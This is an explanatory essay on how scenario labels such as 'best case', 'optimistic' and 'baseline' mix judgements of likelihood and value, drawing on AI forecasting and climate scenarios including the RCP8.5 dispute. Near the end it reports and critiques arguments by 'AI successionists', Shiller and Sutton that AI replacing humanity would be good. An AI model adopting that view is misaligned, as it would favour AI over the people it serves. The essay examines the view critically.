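# Value judgements in the labels of AI scenarios

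## Scenarios, forecasts and the names they are given

A scenario is a structured account of one way the future could unfold, usually offered as one of a set. Governments, companies and research groups write scenarios when they must make decisions whose results depend on events they cannot foresee. In recent years many of them have written scenarios about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) will become, who will control it and how it will affect jobs. Some scenario names describe the future in question ("Plateau"), while others judge how good it is ("best case", "optimistic").

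The word "scenario" comes from theatre and film. Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, a research organisation founded to serve the US Air Force, adopted it for his accounts of how a war might begin and escalate. According to *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019), he liked the word because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting. *The methodological basis for low carbon scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) contrasts RAND's interest in how American strategy would fare under outside threats with *La Prospective*, a French movement of the same period that set out to build a better France and looked for points where the government could intervene. Companies followed, Shell being the best known. People who ask what might happen to them and people who ask how to get what they want therefore both call their work "scenarios", which obscures the difference between the two.

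### Scenario, forecast and projection

Spaniol and Rowland reviewed more than 400 full and partial definitions of a scenario and found more agreement than writers on method suggest, who have complained for decades that there is none. In the composite definition, a scenario concerns the future and the outside forces at work in it, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story or description, and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. It may describe a state of affairs at some date or the chain of events that leads there; Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, count both. The composite definition does not require a scenario to be good or bad, but some definitions include value, such as the one in PBL's *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), a guide from a Dutch government research agency, which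 covers both possible and desirable futures.

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. In 1967 the systems theorist Erich Jantsch used a stricter definition: a probabilistic statement made with relatively high confidence. A forecaster can therefore be wrong if the event does not happen, and has to explain why, whereas a scenario writer said only that it could happen.

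A projection falls between a scenario and a forecast. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has had to distinguish these terms for longer than most. Its *Glossary* defines a projection as a potential future course of some quantity, conditional on assumptions that may or may not come true.

A measure of AI progress shows the difference between a projection and a forecast. METR measures the length of the software tasks that leading AI models can finish on their own about half the time. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, reports that this length has doubled every seven months. It was roughly 4 minutes in March 2024, so at that rate it would reach about 40 minutes by February 2026. That result is correct as a projection whatever happened next, because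 it only calculates what follows from the assumed rate, but it would have been badly wrong as a forecast. The actual figure for February 2026 was 12 hours, according to the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026).

### Why planners write several

A plan based on a single forecast fails if the forecast is wrong, and this risk is large for AI. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress to 2030. On evidence up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues could not rule out either a plateau near the capabilities of that time or systems that broadly surpass people. A plan made for the midpoint of that range might not suit either outcome.

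The usual remedy is to describe several futures and look for actions that do tolerably well in all of them. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* records an exercise of this kind. Participants considered a "Slow" version of 2030, with gradual disruption, and a "Fast" one, with jobs vanishing faster than new ones appear, and asked what was worth starting now in either case. This search doesn't require probabilities, because an action that works in every future on the list works in whichever of them occurs. This helps explain why scenario writers so often leave out likelihoods, as both the Government Office for Science and Hobbs and colleagues do. But when a measure helps in one future and does harm in another, the planner needs to know how likely each one is, and can't learn this from scenarios without probabilities.

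Even a set of scenarios described only as plausible gives some information about likelihood, because the writers have left out futures they judge too unlikely. They seldom say how unlikely a future must be to be left out.

### Possible, probable and preferable

The standard division of futures into possible, probable and preferable goes back to papers published in 1974 and 1981 by Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future, an American research group. Amara also named three premises that he thought underlie the study of the future. *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* (Voros, 2001) paraphrases them: the future is not predetermined, nobody can predict it, and present choices can influence it. The third premise is the reason to include preferable futures, since there would be little use in planning for them if choices made no difference.

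Later writers added classes. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, attaches a verb to each. Possible futures *might* happen, perhaps through knowledge that nobody has yet. Plausible futures *could* happen, given the current understanding of how the world works. Probable futures are *likely to* happen, usually because present trends point that way. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible.

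Preferable futures are those that *should* happen. They overlap all the other classes rather than forming a fourth ring, because a person's preferred future may be the most likely one or a wildly improbable one. Voros calls preferability a value judgement and the other judgements mostly cognitive. Hughes is stricter about how the word is used, and holds that a scenario is preferable only in the context of a defined set of values. "Possible" and "probable" belong to one scale and "preferable" to another, although listing the three together makes them sound like a single scale.

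### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, turned Amara's division into a typology of scenarios. They sort them by the question that the user wants answered, and split each of the three categories in two. (Their own word for the middle category is "explorative".)

| Category | The user's question | Types within the category |
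|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | *Forecast*: what follows if the likeliest development unfolds. *What-if*: what follows if some specified event occurs. |
| Exploratory | What can happen? | *External*: how factors outside the user's control could develop. *Strategic*: what could follow if the user acts in a certain way. |
| Normative | How can we reach a given target? | *Preserving*: by adjusting present arrangements. *Transforming*: by changing a structure that stands in the way. |

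Writing about AI includes examples of each category. The Government Office for Science makes a predictive statement when it writes that AI systems in 2030 "will likely operate even more autonomously". Hobbs and colleagues describe four exploratory futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These are of the external type because they concern what AI developers might achieve, which most governments can do little to determine. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* lists a normative example, a 2025 course in which students design scenarios for 2035 that fit their own vision and priorities. The course teaches backcasting, which means fixing the end state and then working backwards to the steps that would lead to it.

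Kahn would have excluded the predictive row. Börjeson and colleagues keep it because many practitioners call such work a scenario, and that seems the right choice for anyone who wants to understand documents as people write them. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The Field of Scenarios*, add that most real scenarios are hybrids. The British document is a hybrid because its five scenarios are exploratory and come without likelihoods, but its key findings include the forecast just quoted. Readers therefore have to classify each claim in such a document separately.

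### Two quantities

The likelihood of a scenario *s*, written p(*s*), is the probability that the future turns out as *s* describes. Its desirability, written u_i(*s*), is its value to an evaluator *i*, which can be a person, a group or an ethical standard that ranks futures. Unlike likelihood, which is a number between 0 and 1, desirability needs no fixed scale. For many purposes, it is enough to know whether u_i(*s*) is greater than u_i(*t*), which means that evaluator *i* ranks *s* above *t*.

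A story with names, dates and dialogue will almost certainly not come true in every detail, so p(*s*) makes sense only if *s* covers all futures that share the story's main features. The probabilities in a set must add up to 1 only if the scenarios exclude one another and cover every possible future. The Government Office for Science states that its five scenarios can blend into or follow one another, so their probabilities could sum to more than 1. They could also sum to less, since the real future may resemble none of them. The office also assumes no new policy by the British government, so any probability given to its scenarios is conditional on that assumption.

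The probability p(*s*) has no index for an evaluator because stating it doesn't require saying what anyone wants. Suppose a translator whose income depends on machines staying mediocre and a patient who hopes that AI will speed the search for a drug both consider a future in which AI progress stalls. They read the same evidence, and both put the chance of a stall by 2030 at, say, 15 percent. Neither has to mention a wish to state that figure, and whether progress stalls doesn't depend on what either of them wants.

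The translator thinks a stall would be better than rapid progress, and the patient thinks it would be worse. More evidence about AI need not resolve their disagreement, because they may already agree on everything that would happen. They differ over whose gains and losses count, and for how much. The phrase "the value of a stall" is incomplete unless an evaluator is named, just as "to the left" is incomplete without a reference point.

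Probabilities can also depend on who assigns them. Voros regards all his classes, including the probable, as subjective judgements that people make in the present, and two forecasters with different information will give different numbers. One could write p_j(*s*) for the estimate of forecaster *j*. This index would identify who made the estimate, whereas the index on u identifies whose standard is used to judge the future. Forecasters are trying to estimate the same thing, and over many forecasts anyone can check their numbers against what happened. No later event settles in the same way whether the translator or the patient had the right ranking. Even if one ranking is correct for everybody, as a philosopher may argue, a particular ethical standard takes the place of *i*, and a reader still needs to know which.

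The two quantities can affect each other through what people do. Voros gives the example of the Moon landing, which President Kennedy wanted in 1961 but nobody yet knew how to achieve. Because he wanted it, the United States spent the decade acquiring the knowledge, and the landing went from possible to plausible to probable before it happened in 1969. A high u for a powerful evaluator raised p by leading to spending and engineering work, but the landing's appeal did not in itself make it more likely.

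Some familiar words combine the two quantities by definition. "Risk", for example, covers both the chance of an event and how bad its consequences would be. The IPCC defines it as the potential for adverse consequences, and adds that the definition recognises "the diversity of values and objectives" attached to the systems at stake. The index *i* serves the same purpose in the notation.

### What a name does

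Scenario writers usually choose names once the content is settled, but readers see the names first. A name can serve up to four purposes. The most basic is to identify a scenario so that people in a meeting know which one they are discussing, and "Scenario 3" would be enough for that.

A better name also summarises its scenario. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, "Plateau" is the future in which AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. A reader who has forgotten the rest can recover the main point from the name.

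Writers also persuade through the names they choose, sometimes unintentionally. Bishop and colleagues want a good scenario to get readers' attention and make them consider whether they are ready. A vivid name helps with that, but it can also bias readers' judgement of the scenario. "Plateau" and the OECD paper's "Progress Stalls" describe much the same course of events, but "stalls" suggests that something has gone wrong, as with an engine, while "plateau" only describes a shape. A campaigner for slower development could call the same future "Breathing Space". These names don't change p(*s*), but each suggests a different u.

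The remaining job of a label is to rank. "Best case", "worst case", "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are evaluative labels, which place one future above or below another. Demos Helsinki's *Learning about the future through scenarios* describes the old trio of best case, worst case and business as usual as more or less obsolete, partly because readers mistake the middle scenario for a prediction, but the words are still widely used. They do the simpler jobs badly. Two reports may each contain an "optimistic scenario" and have nothing else in common, because the adjective doesn't describe what happens in either. It gives a judgement instead, which could concern p(*s*), u_i(*s*) for an unnamed evaluator, or some blend of the two.

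## What "best case", "optimistic" and "baseline" can mean

### Five uses of "optimistic"

Project managers use "optimistic" in a narrow and exact sense. In PERT (Program Evaluation and Review Technique), a planning method that the US Navy developed in the late 1950s for its Polaris missile programme, the planner estimates an optimistic time *a*, a most likely time *m* and a pessimistic time *b* for each task. The usual formula for the expected time is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. If a software test takes 4 days when everything goes right, 6 in the most likely case and 14 when nearly everything goes wrong, the expected time is (4 + 24 + 14)/6 = 7 days. "Optimistic" here labels an extreme value of one variable, and "shortest" could replace it. But "optimistic" also implies that sooner is better, which is more likely to be true for a planner with a deadline than for a contractor who bills by the day.

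A doctor who says she is "optimistic that the treatment will work" means that the outcomes that would be good enough for the patient have a high total probability. This is a mixed claim, an empirical claim in which a value judgement defines at least one term. The doctor and patient could agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about whether survival with a severe disability counts as success.

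The "optimistic scenario" in a set usually describes a good outcome whatever its probability, and the speaker often means to warn that it is improbable. By contrast, being "optimistic that" something will happen implies thinking it probable. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the design of the newest climate scenarios, told E&E News, an American energy and environment news service, in 2026 that in the best pathway his group could think of, global warming passes 1.5°C, reaches about 1.7 or 1.8°C and then comes back down. He added that even that was optimistic.

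In technology, people also use "optimistic" to describe forecasts of fast progress. An engineer with "optimistic timelines" expects powerful AI soon, and may dread it. A translator who hopes that progress will stall would not welcome such a forecast, and some AI scenario reports describe futures in which gains in capabilities are themselves bad news. Alignment researchers similarly call an assumption optimistic when it makes AI systems easy to align with human intentions.

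Optimism can also be an attitude. A company's founder may accept that it has a one in ten chance of surviving and still call herself optimistic, because she is describing how she intends to face the odds. Her statement contains no probability or ranking of futures that anyone could check.

These uses are easy to confuse in writing about AI. If a scenario labelled "optimistic" has AI systems doing most office work by 2030, its writers may mean that 2030 is the earliest date they take seriously, that they would welcome the change, or that they expect it. If they meant "early" and a reader understands "welcome", the reader will attribute to them a value judgement they didn't make.

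### A definition of "best case"

"Best case" looks more exact, because "best" is a superlative and a superlative picks out one member of a group. The quantities p(*s*) and u_i(*s*) are enough to define it. Take a set *S* of scenarios and a plausibility threshold θ, the cut-off below which a future is too unlikely to include. Then:

best case = the scenario *s* in *S* with the highest u_i(*s*), among those with p(*s*) ≥ θ

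The worst case is the scenario with the lowest u_i(*s*) under the same condition. Neither phrase identifies a scenario until the writer has specified the set, the threshold, the evaluator and the measure.

The set matters because writers can only choose from futures they have thought of. If they consider only futures in which private companies develop AI, a public project can't be their best case, however good it would be. Without a threshold there may be no best case, since for almost any good future writers can imagine a better and less likely one. The evaluator ranks the futures, and the measure specifies what they are ranked by, for which people and at what date. A finance minister could rank the same futures differently by national income in 2030 than by unemployment in 2040, so naming the minister doesn't determine the ranking.

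The British government's National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies the country might face, shows how explicit a writer can be about what a scenario label means. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst case", meaning the worst plausible version of the event. They explain that they leave out versions so unlikely that preparing for them would take a disproportionate share of resources. They score the impact on stated scales, including deaths and economic cost, and give the likelihood separately.

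"Best case" is harder to define than "worst case", partly because it lacks a threshold and partly because people agree less about what would be best. People who want very different futures mostly agree that the deaths in a pandemic are bad, so officials can describe a worst case without much argument about whose standard they are using.

### Three futures and three evaluators

An invented example shows how much the choices matter. Suppose AI progress up to some date will be Fast, Steady or Slow, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Three evaluators accept these probabilities and score each future from 0 to 100. The first gives priority to economic growth, the second to jobs, and the third to avoiding a catastrophe.

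| Evaluator | Fast (p = 0.2) | Steady (p = 0.5) | Slow (p = 0.3) | Expected value | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth first | 100 | 60 | 20 | 56 | Fast |
| Jobs first | 10 | 60 | 80 | 56 | Slow |
| Catastrophe-averse | 0 | 50 | 90 | 52 | Slow |

The expected value is the average of the scores, weighted by probability. For the growth-first evaluator it is 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 56, and for the jobs-first evaluator it is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 56. The two expect things to go equally well overall, even though each one's best case is the other's worst. An author who labels Fast "the best case" has adopted the growth-first view, perhaps without noticing the alternative.

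The two expected values of 56 are equal only if both evaluators use the same scale. Doubling all of one evaluator's scores would double that evaluator's expected value without changing which scenario is the best case. Evaluators can therefore name a best case without agreeing on what the points mean, but they need that agreement to compare their totals.

With a threshold of 0.25, Fast drops out of the set, and the growth-first evaluator's best case becomes Steady, with a score of 60 instead of 100. The best case for the other two evaluators is still Slow, but their worst case changes. The jobs-first evaluator's worst case was Fast, with a score of 10, and is now Steady, with a score of 60, even though Fast still has one chance in five of happening.

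Which scenario counts as the best case also depends on how finely the futures are divided. Suppose the threshold stays at 0.25 but Slow is split into "slow because of regulation" and "slow because of technical limits", each with a probability of 0.15. Both fall below the threshold, which leaves Steady as the only scenario. It is then everyone's best case and everyone's worst case, even though nobody has revised a probability or a value.

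"Optimistic" in the doctor's sense gives another answer. If a future counts as good when it scores at least 60, the probability of a good outcome is 0.7 for the growth-first evaluator, 0.8 for the jobs-first one and 0.3 for the catastrophe-averse one. If the threshold drops to 50, the last figure rises to 0.8, because Steady then counts as good. A statement such as "there is an 80 percent chance that AI goes well" can therefore depend heavily on the speaker's threshold.

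### "Most likely" and "baseline"

All three evaluators agree that Steady is the most likely future, because likelihood doesn't depend on their values. It does depend on how the possible futures are divided into scenarios. Splitting Steady into two versions with a probability of 0.25 each makes Slow the most likely scenario, at 0.3. The label is correct both times, but a reader who plans only for "the most likely scenario" would plan for a different future after the split.

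Textbooks often list "most likely" alongside "best" and "worst". *Environmental Forecasting and Scenario Building*, a teaching module for business students, treats "best, worst and most likely" as a simple scale for assigning probabilities. Its example is a collapse of the euro through a chain of events that includes a Greek default and a run on the banks. In the best case every link in the chain has a low probability, in the worst case every link has a high probability, and in the most likely case the probabilities are mixed. "Best" here means that a bad event is improbable. An investor who had bet against the euro would swap "best" and "worst", and the scale cannot describe a future that is both the best and the most likely.

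*Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, from a handbook for planners, attributes some of these sets to a drafting habit. Planners often build four scenarios using two uncertainties as axes, and if they mark the ends of each axis "yes" and "no", they tend to end up with a good future, a bad one and the status quo. The handbook recommends describing each end with three or four phrases, so that the two ends differ in kind and neither is simply better.

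"Baseline" is mainly used for comparison, though it too sounds like a statement about likelihood. Legal Planet's *Scenarios* (2018), a post on an environmental law blog, discusses the long-range energy "projections" of the US government's energy statistics agency. These assume no changes in technology or policy and no oil boycotts or revolutions. Some such change is almost certain over 10 or 20 years, so the projections have a very poor record as predictions. They are still useful as a reference point for measuring the effect of a new law or a supply shock.

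A sound baseline can describe an unlikely future. Suppose that, if policy stayed frozen for 20 years, energy use would have an 80 percent chance of staying within the projected range. If the chance of such a freeze is 5 percent, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percent. A reader who takes "baseline" to mean "what will probably happen" confuses the 80 percent chance, which assumes the freeze, with the 4 percent chance that both occur.

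"Business as usual" makes that mistake easier because it also implies that present conduct leads to this future. The phrase is reassuring in a company but a warning in climate campaigns, and people disagreed for years over whether it should be applied to one climate pathway.

### The IPCC's refusal to rank, 2000

The IPCC had tried early on to keep such labels off its scenarios. Its *Emissions Scenarios* (2000) contains 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, which six modelling groups built on four storylines about population, economic growth and technology. The writing team said it had no preference among the scenarios and made no judgement about their "probability or desirability", which rules out both p and u. It named no best guess, and the IPCC added that there is no single business-as-usual path.

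The IPCC's *Narrative Scenarios and Storylines* explains that the IPCC team settled on four storylines partly so that readers could not take a middle one as the most likely. After many attempts at short, catchy titles, the team chose simple ones (A1, A2, B1 and B2) to avoid overemphasising the "positive" or "negative" features that the IPCC saw in every storyline.

Although the team declined to rank the scenarios, it had already chosen which kinds to include. It left out "disaster" scenarios. It also left out futures in which emissions stay low because economies stagnate or shrink, reasoning that people in such a world would have more immediate problems than greenhouse gases. All 40 futures are generally more affluent than the world of 2000. The titles were neutral, but readers who feared a poorer world could not find one in the set.

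Leaving out probabilities created another difficulty, since some users needed them. By 2001, climate modellers who wanted a probability range for future warming had treated the scenarios as equally likely. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, defended the original approach, arguing that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess the most likely one. The IPCC (2007) later reviewed the dispute and set out the opposing argument that if experts do not assign probabilities, decision-makers will do it themselves, without the techniques that help to control known biases. Others replied that when experts do not understand a system well, or disagree about how it works, their probabilities may misrepresent the uncertainty. That is a fair warning about false precision, but what the modellers did in 2001 supports the case for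 having experts assign probabilities, because equal weights are also a judgement about likelihood, which the writing team had not made.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

About a decade later, climate researchers drew up a new set of pathways, and many readers gave the highest one the label that the IPCC had rejected. It is called RCP8.5, short for "representative concentration pathway" and the extra 8.5 watts per square metre that human influences trap by 2100. In it, emissions are very high, coal use stays heavy throughout the century, and warming reaches around 5°C by 2100.

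In *Emissions*, a commentary in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020) asked their colleagues to stop using this worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that nobody had intended the pathway as business as usual. He, Peters and fellow climate scientist Piers Forster also wrote that such scenarios were designed to show worst-case futures, and were not the most likely result even if the world made no effort to prevent them.

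In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), the climate scientist Michael Mann replied that the commentary was itself misleading. He pointed out that a newspaper article highly dismissive of rapid emission cuts had already relied on an earlier piece by Hausfather with a similar message. This is an objection to how people would use a lower baseline, and it leaves open whether the lower baseline is more accurate. Gavin Schmidt, in *BAU wow wow* (2020), was content to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think this would change much of substance.

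The strongest empirical defence came that August. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) reported that the pathway was within 1 percent of the world's total emissions so far, and was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. The match with past emissions does little to settle what will happen by 2100, because pathways with nearly the same past can end far apart. The match to mid-century bears directly on the dispute because it concerns where present policies lead, but a pathway can match until 2050 and still be a poor guide to the next 50 years.

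What counts as "usual" also changes over time. Pep Canadell, who directs the Global Carbon Project, a research network that tracks emissions, told Inside Climate News in 2020 that the label had seemed accurate when China's coal use was growing rapidly. By 2020, most of the research projecting continued rapid growth in coal use was about ten years old, but people still relied on it. Canadell added that many scientists had used the pathway to study sea levels and heat waves because they wanted to show the dramatic effects of extreme warming.

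That is a legitimate reason to run a scenario. An engineer who designs a sea wall may want to know what 5°C of warming would do, even if it is improbable, just as British officials want a reasonable worst case. The problem was the label, which made a future chosen for how bad it would be sound like the default. As a result, a judgement about u influenced what readers believed about p.

Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" also made it easy for opponents to say it was wrong, because the label in effect presented the pathway as a forecast. When researchers retired the pathway in 2026, President Donald Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026, *On the death of RCP8.5*).

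### The climate scenarios of 2026

The scenarios in the replacement set are named with unusual care. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes seven scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, all named after their emissions: High, High-to-Low, Medium, Medium-to-Low, Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative. The names describe only what happens to emissions, so readers can decide for themselves how good or bad that is.

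The set no longer includes a world without climate policy. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, explains that such a baseline once made sense but no longer does, because governments have already acted and "business" is no longer "usual". The blog argues that it is more useful to ask what follows from current policies, current aspirations or possible backsliding. In the Medium scenario, the policies of 2025 stay frozen. In the High scenario, governments roll their policies back, and van Vuuren and colleagues explicitly state that this is not a business-as-usual scenario.

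They also acknowledge that plausibility is a subjective judgement. A scenario qualifies if its likelihood is "non-negligible", and they give no figure for that. The emissions of the old high pathway now fail this test because renewable energy has become cheaper, climate policy has emerged and recent emissions have grown less than the pathway assumed. The same test raised the bottom of the range. Hausfather (2026) writes in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that a future that never exceeds 1.5°C is no longer plausible, so even Very Low peaks at around 1.8°C. For someone who ranks futures by warming alone, the best case is now worse than before, even though their values haven't changed.

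Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities, but their design implies a partial order of likelihood. They made High "as high as plausible" and Very Low "as low as plausible", and they expect people to consider both less likely than the scenarios in between. They also warn readers not to treat Medium as the most likely future, though its name may encourage that reading. In 2000 the IPCC chose an even number of storylines so that none would look central, but the new set has seven scenarios, including one called Medium.

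Another weakness of names like "High" is that they only rank a scenario against others in its set. Hausfather puts the new High at 3.3°C of warming in 2100, while the highest scenarios in the three previous rounds of IPCC reports reached 4.6 to 4.9°C. In *ScenarioMIP experiment names*, an online discussion among the modellers, one participant worried that later projects would reuse "high" and "low" for scenarios that were not comparable. The modellers responded by adding the number of the modelling round to the technical identifiers, which few people outside the field will see. High, for example, is "scen7-h".

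People still use the older vocabulary even though the scenarios have neutral names. E&E News reported that scientists had replaced their most extreme scenario with "a new worst-case scenario". In September 2026 Hausfather and the journalist David Wallace-Wells described the set in a newspaper article as a new round of "forecasts". In *Fool Us Once*, Roger Pielke (2026), a long-standing critic of how researchers have used RCP8.5, objected that the set contains no forecasts, which is correct under the definitions that van Vuuren and colleagues give. But Pielke also wanted a reference case, and he proposed treating the span from Medium-to-Low to Medium, about 2.3 to 3.0°C in 2100, as the equivalent of a baseline. He supports the choice by comparing those figures with other projections based on current policies and national pledges, so readers can at least see what "baseline" refers to and dispute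 it.

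## The argument that evaluative labels hide value judgements

"Business as usual" misled readers about how likely a climate pathway was. A label such as "best case" can mislead them about something else, namely which futures they have reason to want. Several writers in futures studies, the academic field that grew up around scenarios, have made this complaint. It amounts to an argument with four premises:

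1. To call a future "best" is to rank it by some standard.
2. The people who use the scenarios hold different standards.
3. The label presents the ranking as part of the description.
4. Readers therefore take over a judgement that nobody has shown them.

The argument is about the value assigned to a scenario, u_i(*s*), and does not imply that anyone has the probabilities wrong. It also does not assume that all standards are equally good, because people can disagree about how to rank scenarios even if one ranking is correct.

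Premise 1 is almost trivially true, but it holds only for labels that rank scenarios as better or worse. The argument doesn't apply when a project planner uses "optimistic" to mean "shortest", or when an engineer uses "optimistic timelines" to mean "soon". The other premises need more support.

### Dator's four futures

The bluntest rejection of evaluative labels comes from Jim Dator, a political scientist who taught futures studies at the University of Hawaii for decades. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, describes how he collected images of the future from corporate plans, laws, science fiction, opinion polls and the closing chapters of books. He found that he could sort nearly all of them into four piles:

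- **Continued Growth**, the official view of modern governments, in which the economy keeps expanding.
- **Collapse**, from any of many causes, ending either in extinction or in a simpler form of society.
- **Discipline**, in which people organise life around religious, ecological or other values because they find endless growth undesirable or impossible.
- **Transformation**, in which technologies such as robotics and AI turn humanity into something "posthuman".

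Dator argues that all four futures have good and bad features, and that no scenario is a best case or a worst case. He is most insistent about Collapse. Many people would welcome the end of the economic rat race, he writes, and every disaster has winners. Lawyers, doctors, police officers and soldiers already earn good livings from other people's misfortunes.

These examples support premise 2 by showing that people with different lives and tastes would rank the same future differently, but they don't show that there is no best case. Collapse could be the best case for someone who longs for village life and the worst for someone who needs dialysis three times a week. Both people have a best and a worst case, though no future is best independently of who evaluates it. Dator's own workshops depend on such rankings, because they end with the participants choosing a future they prefer.

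Dator also argues from his workshops, where groups usually find a way to live successfully in whichever future he assigns them. He takes this as evidence that no future is the worst case, but it is only evidence that people adapt. A man who has learned to live well after losing a leg may still think he was better off with two. Dator's Collapse also includes the extinction of all humans, which would leave no winners, so his point about winners covers only the milder versions.

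Dator also writes that all four generic futures are equally probable in the long run. This is a claim about p(*s*), and he offers no evidence for it. Equal odds would give each future 25 percent, but that figure depends on how he divides the futures. For a class at the International Space University he used five, two of which were versions of Continued Growth, so equal odds would give Continued Growth 40 percent.

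The phrase "in the long run" creates another problem, because growth can end but extinction is permanent. If the chance of extinction were one in a thousand each year, the cumulative chance would be about 5 percent after 50 years and 63 percent after 1,000. Four futures that were equally probable at one date would therefore be unlikely to remain so.

Dator seems to treat the four futures as equally likely because he thinks nobody can accurately predict anything but the narrowest and nearest matters. He may be right about prediction, but someone who can't tell how likely the futures are can't tell that they are equally likely. A teacher can still give them equal time without claiming anything about their odds. An earlier version of Dator's view was more careful. *A Methodological Interlude*, a blog post from the Institute for the Future, quotes him from 1998 as saying only that he tries not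 to assume that any of the four is the most likely, and that terms such as "best case" are "irrelevant here".

### Whose future?

Other critics made the complaint political. In *Colonizing the Future* (1993), the British-Pakistani writer Ziauddin Sardar argued that futures studies was becoming a way to marginalise non-Western cultures, because its practitioners treated the West's expectations as everyone's future and left most of the world only to catch up.

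Sohail Inayatullah's causal layered analysis (1998) is a method for finding such assumptions. It examines a claim about the future at four levels: the headline, the social causes, the worldview that makes those causes seem natural, and the underlying metaphor. Suppose a consultancy's "best case" is that AI doubles economic growth by 2035. The growth figure is the headline, and the causes might be heavy investment and light regulation. The worldview is that a larger economy makes a better society, and the metaphor may be a race. Someone who rejects that worldview can accept the headline and the causes but still object to the word "best".

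In *Making scenario interventions matter*, Cairns and Wright treat the issue as one of power and ask whose definition of good should prevail. They recommend testing each scenario with questions from the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, who asks where we are going, whether that is desirable, what should be done, and who gains and who loses, "by which mechanisms of power". To answer the question about gains and losses, a planner has to work out u_i(*s*) for each group. Cairns and Wright say this isn't relativism, since they expect people to weigh competing values and find some better than others. They also concede that no evidence from practice supported an earlier method of theirs, which was built on the same questions.

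Premise 2 is sometimes false. If a company's directors commission scenarios for their own use and care only about profit, they will understand "best case" to mean the most profitable case. The argument has force when a report goes to a public with differing values, as government reports and most published AI scenarios do.

### Does everyone rank extinction last?

Even a mixed public might agree on the case that dominates writing about advanced AI. Surely everyone ranks human extinction last?

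Most people consider human extinction bad, though the majority is smaller than one might guess. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports that in two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66 and 70 percent of participants said extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Between 6.5 and 9.1 percent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. In an earlier American study, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, 78 percent of 183 participants called extinction bad, but they could choose only between "bad" and "not bad", which may account for some of the difference.

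Some of this disagreement comes from different expectations about the future rather than different values. In the earlier study, people who expected a better future tended to judge extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51. Two people with the same values could therefore give different answers because one expects a grim century. However, calling extinction bad is a weaker judgement than ranking it as the worst outcome. Someone who fears a future of enormous suffering may think that extinction is bad but that such a future would be worse.

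Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes "AI successionists", a small but well-connected group who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would welcome handing the world over to it, even if people died out. The article reports on a symposium in New York in September 2025 that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Its organiser, the market researcher Daniel Faggella, wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor". In a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life.

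The philosopher Derek Shiller argues carefully for the view in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant trait of natural minds, including consciousness, but without human vices such as cruelty. He adds a principle that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice, even if it changes who will exist. Land, energy and materials are finite, and in his scenario they would support better lives if artificial beings had them. He concludes that the good and decent thing would be for humanity to arrange its own extinction. He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that each human generation could be smaller than the last.

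A reader can reject this conclusion without disagreeing about values, by doubting that such minds would be conscious. Shiller assumes they would be, and says he can't properly defend that assumption in the paper. But someone who grants his assumptions and still objects must give some weight to humanity itself, beyond the well-being of whoever exists. Vox's reporter does this by arguing that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". That is the case for the index *i*, but it doesn't refute Shiller, who could answer that the artificial beings' lives would be valuable to them.

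In the interview *Richard Sutton*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. He argued that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion, so the two agreed about p, but they disagreed about u. Sutton thought that people could choose whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or to be horrified by them. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that he would want to know which kind was coming.

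Sutton is less careful elsewhere. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he writes that AI can be viewed as the inevitable next step in the universe's development, "in which case it should be embraced". NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports him calling the outcome an "unalloyed good". But inevitability gives no reason to embrace an outcome. People may have to accept an outcome they can't avoid and still think it terrible.

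### Existing people and future people

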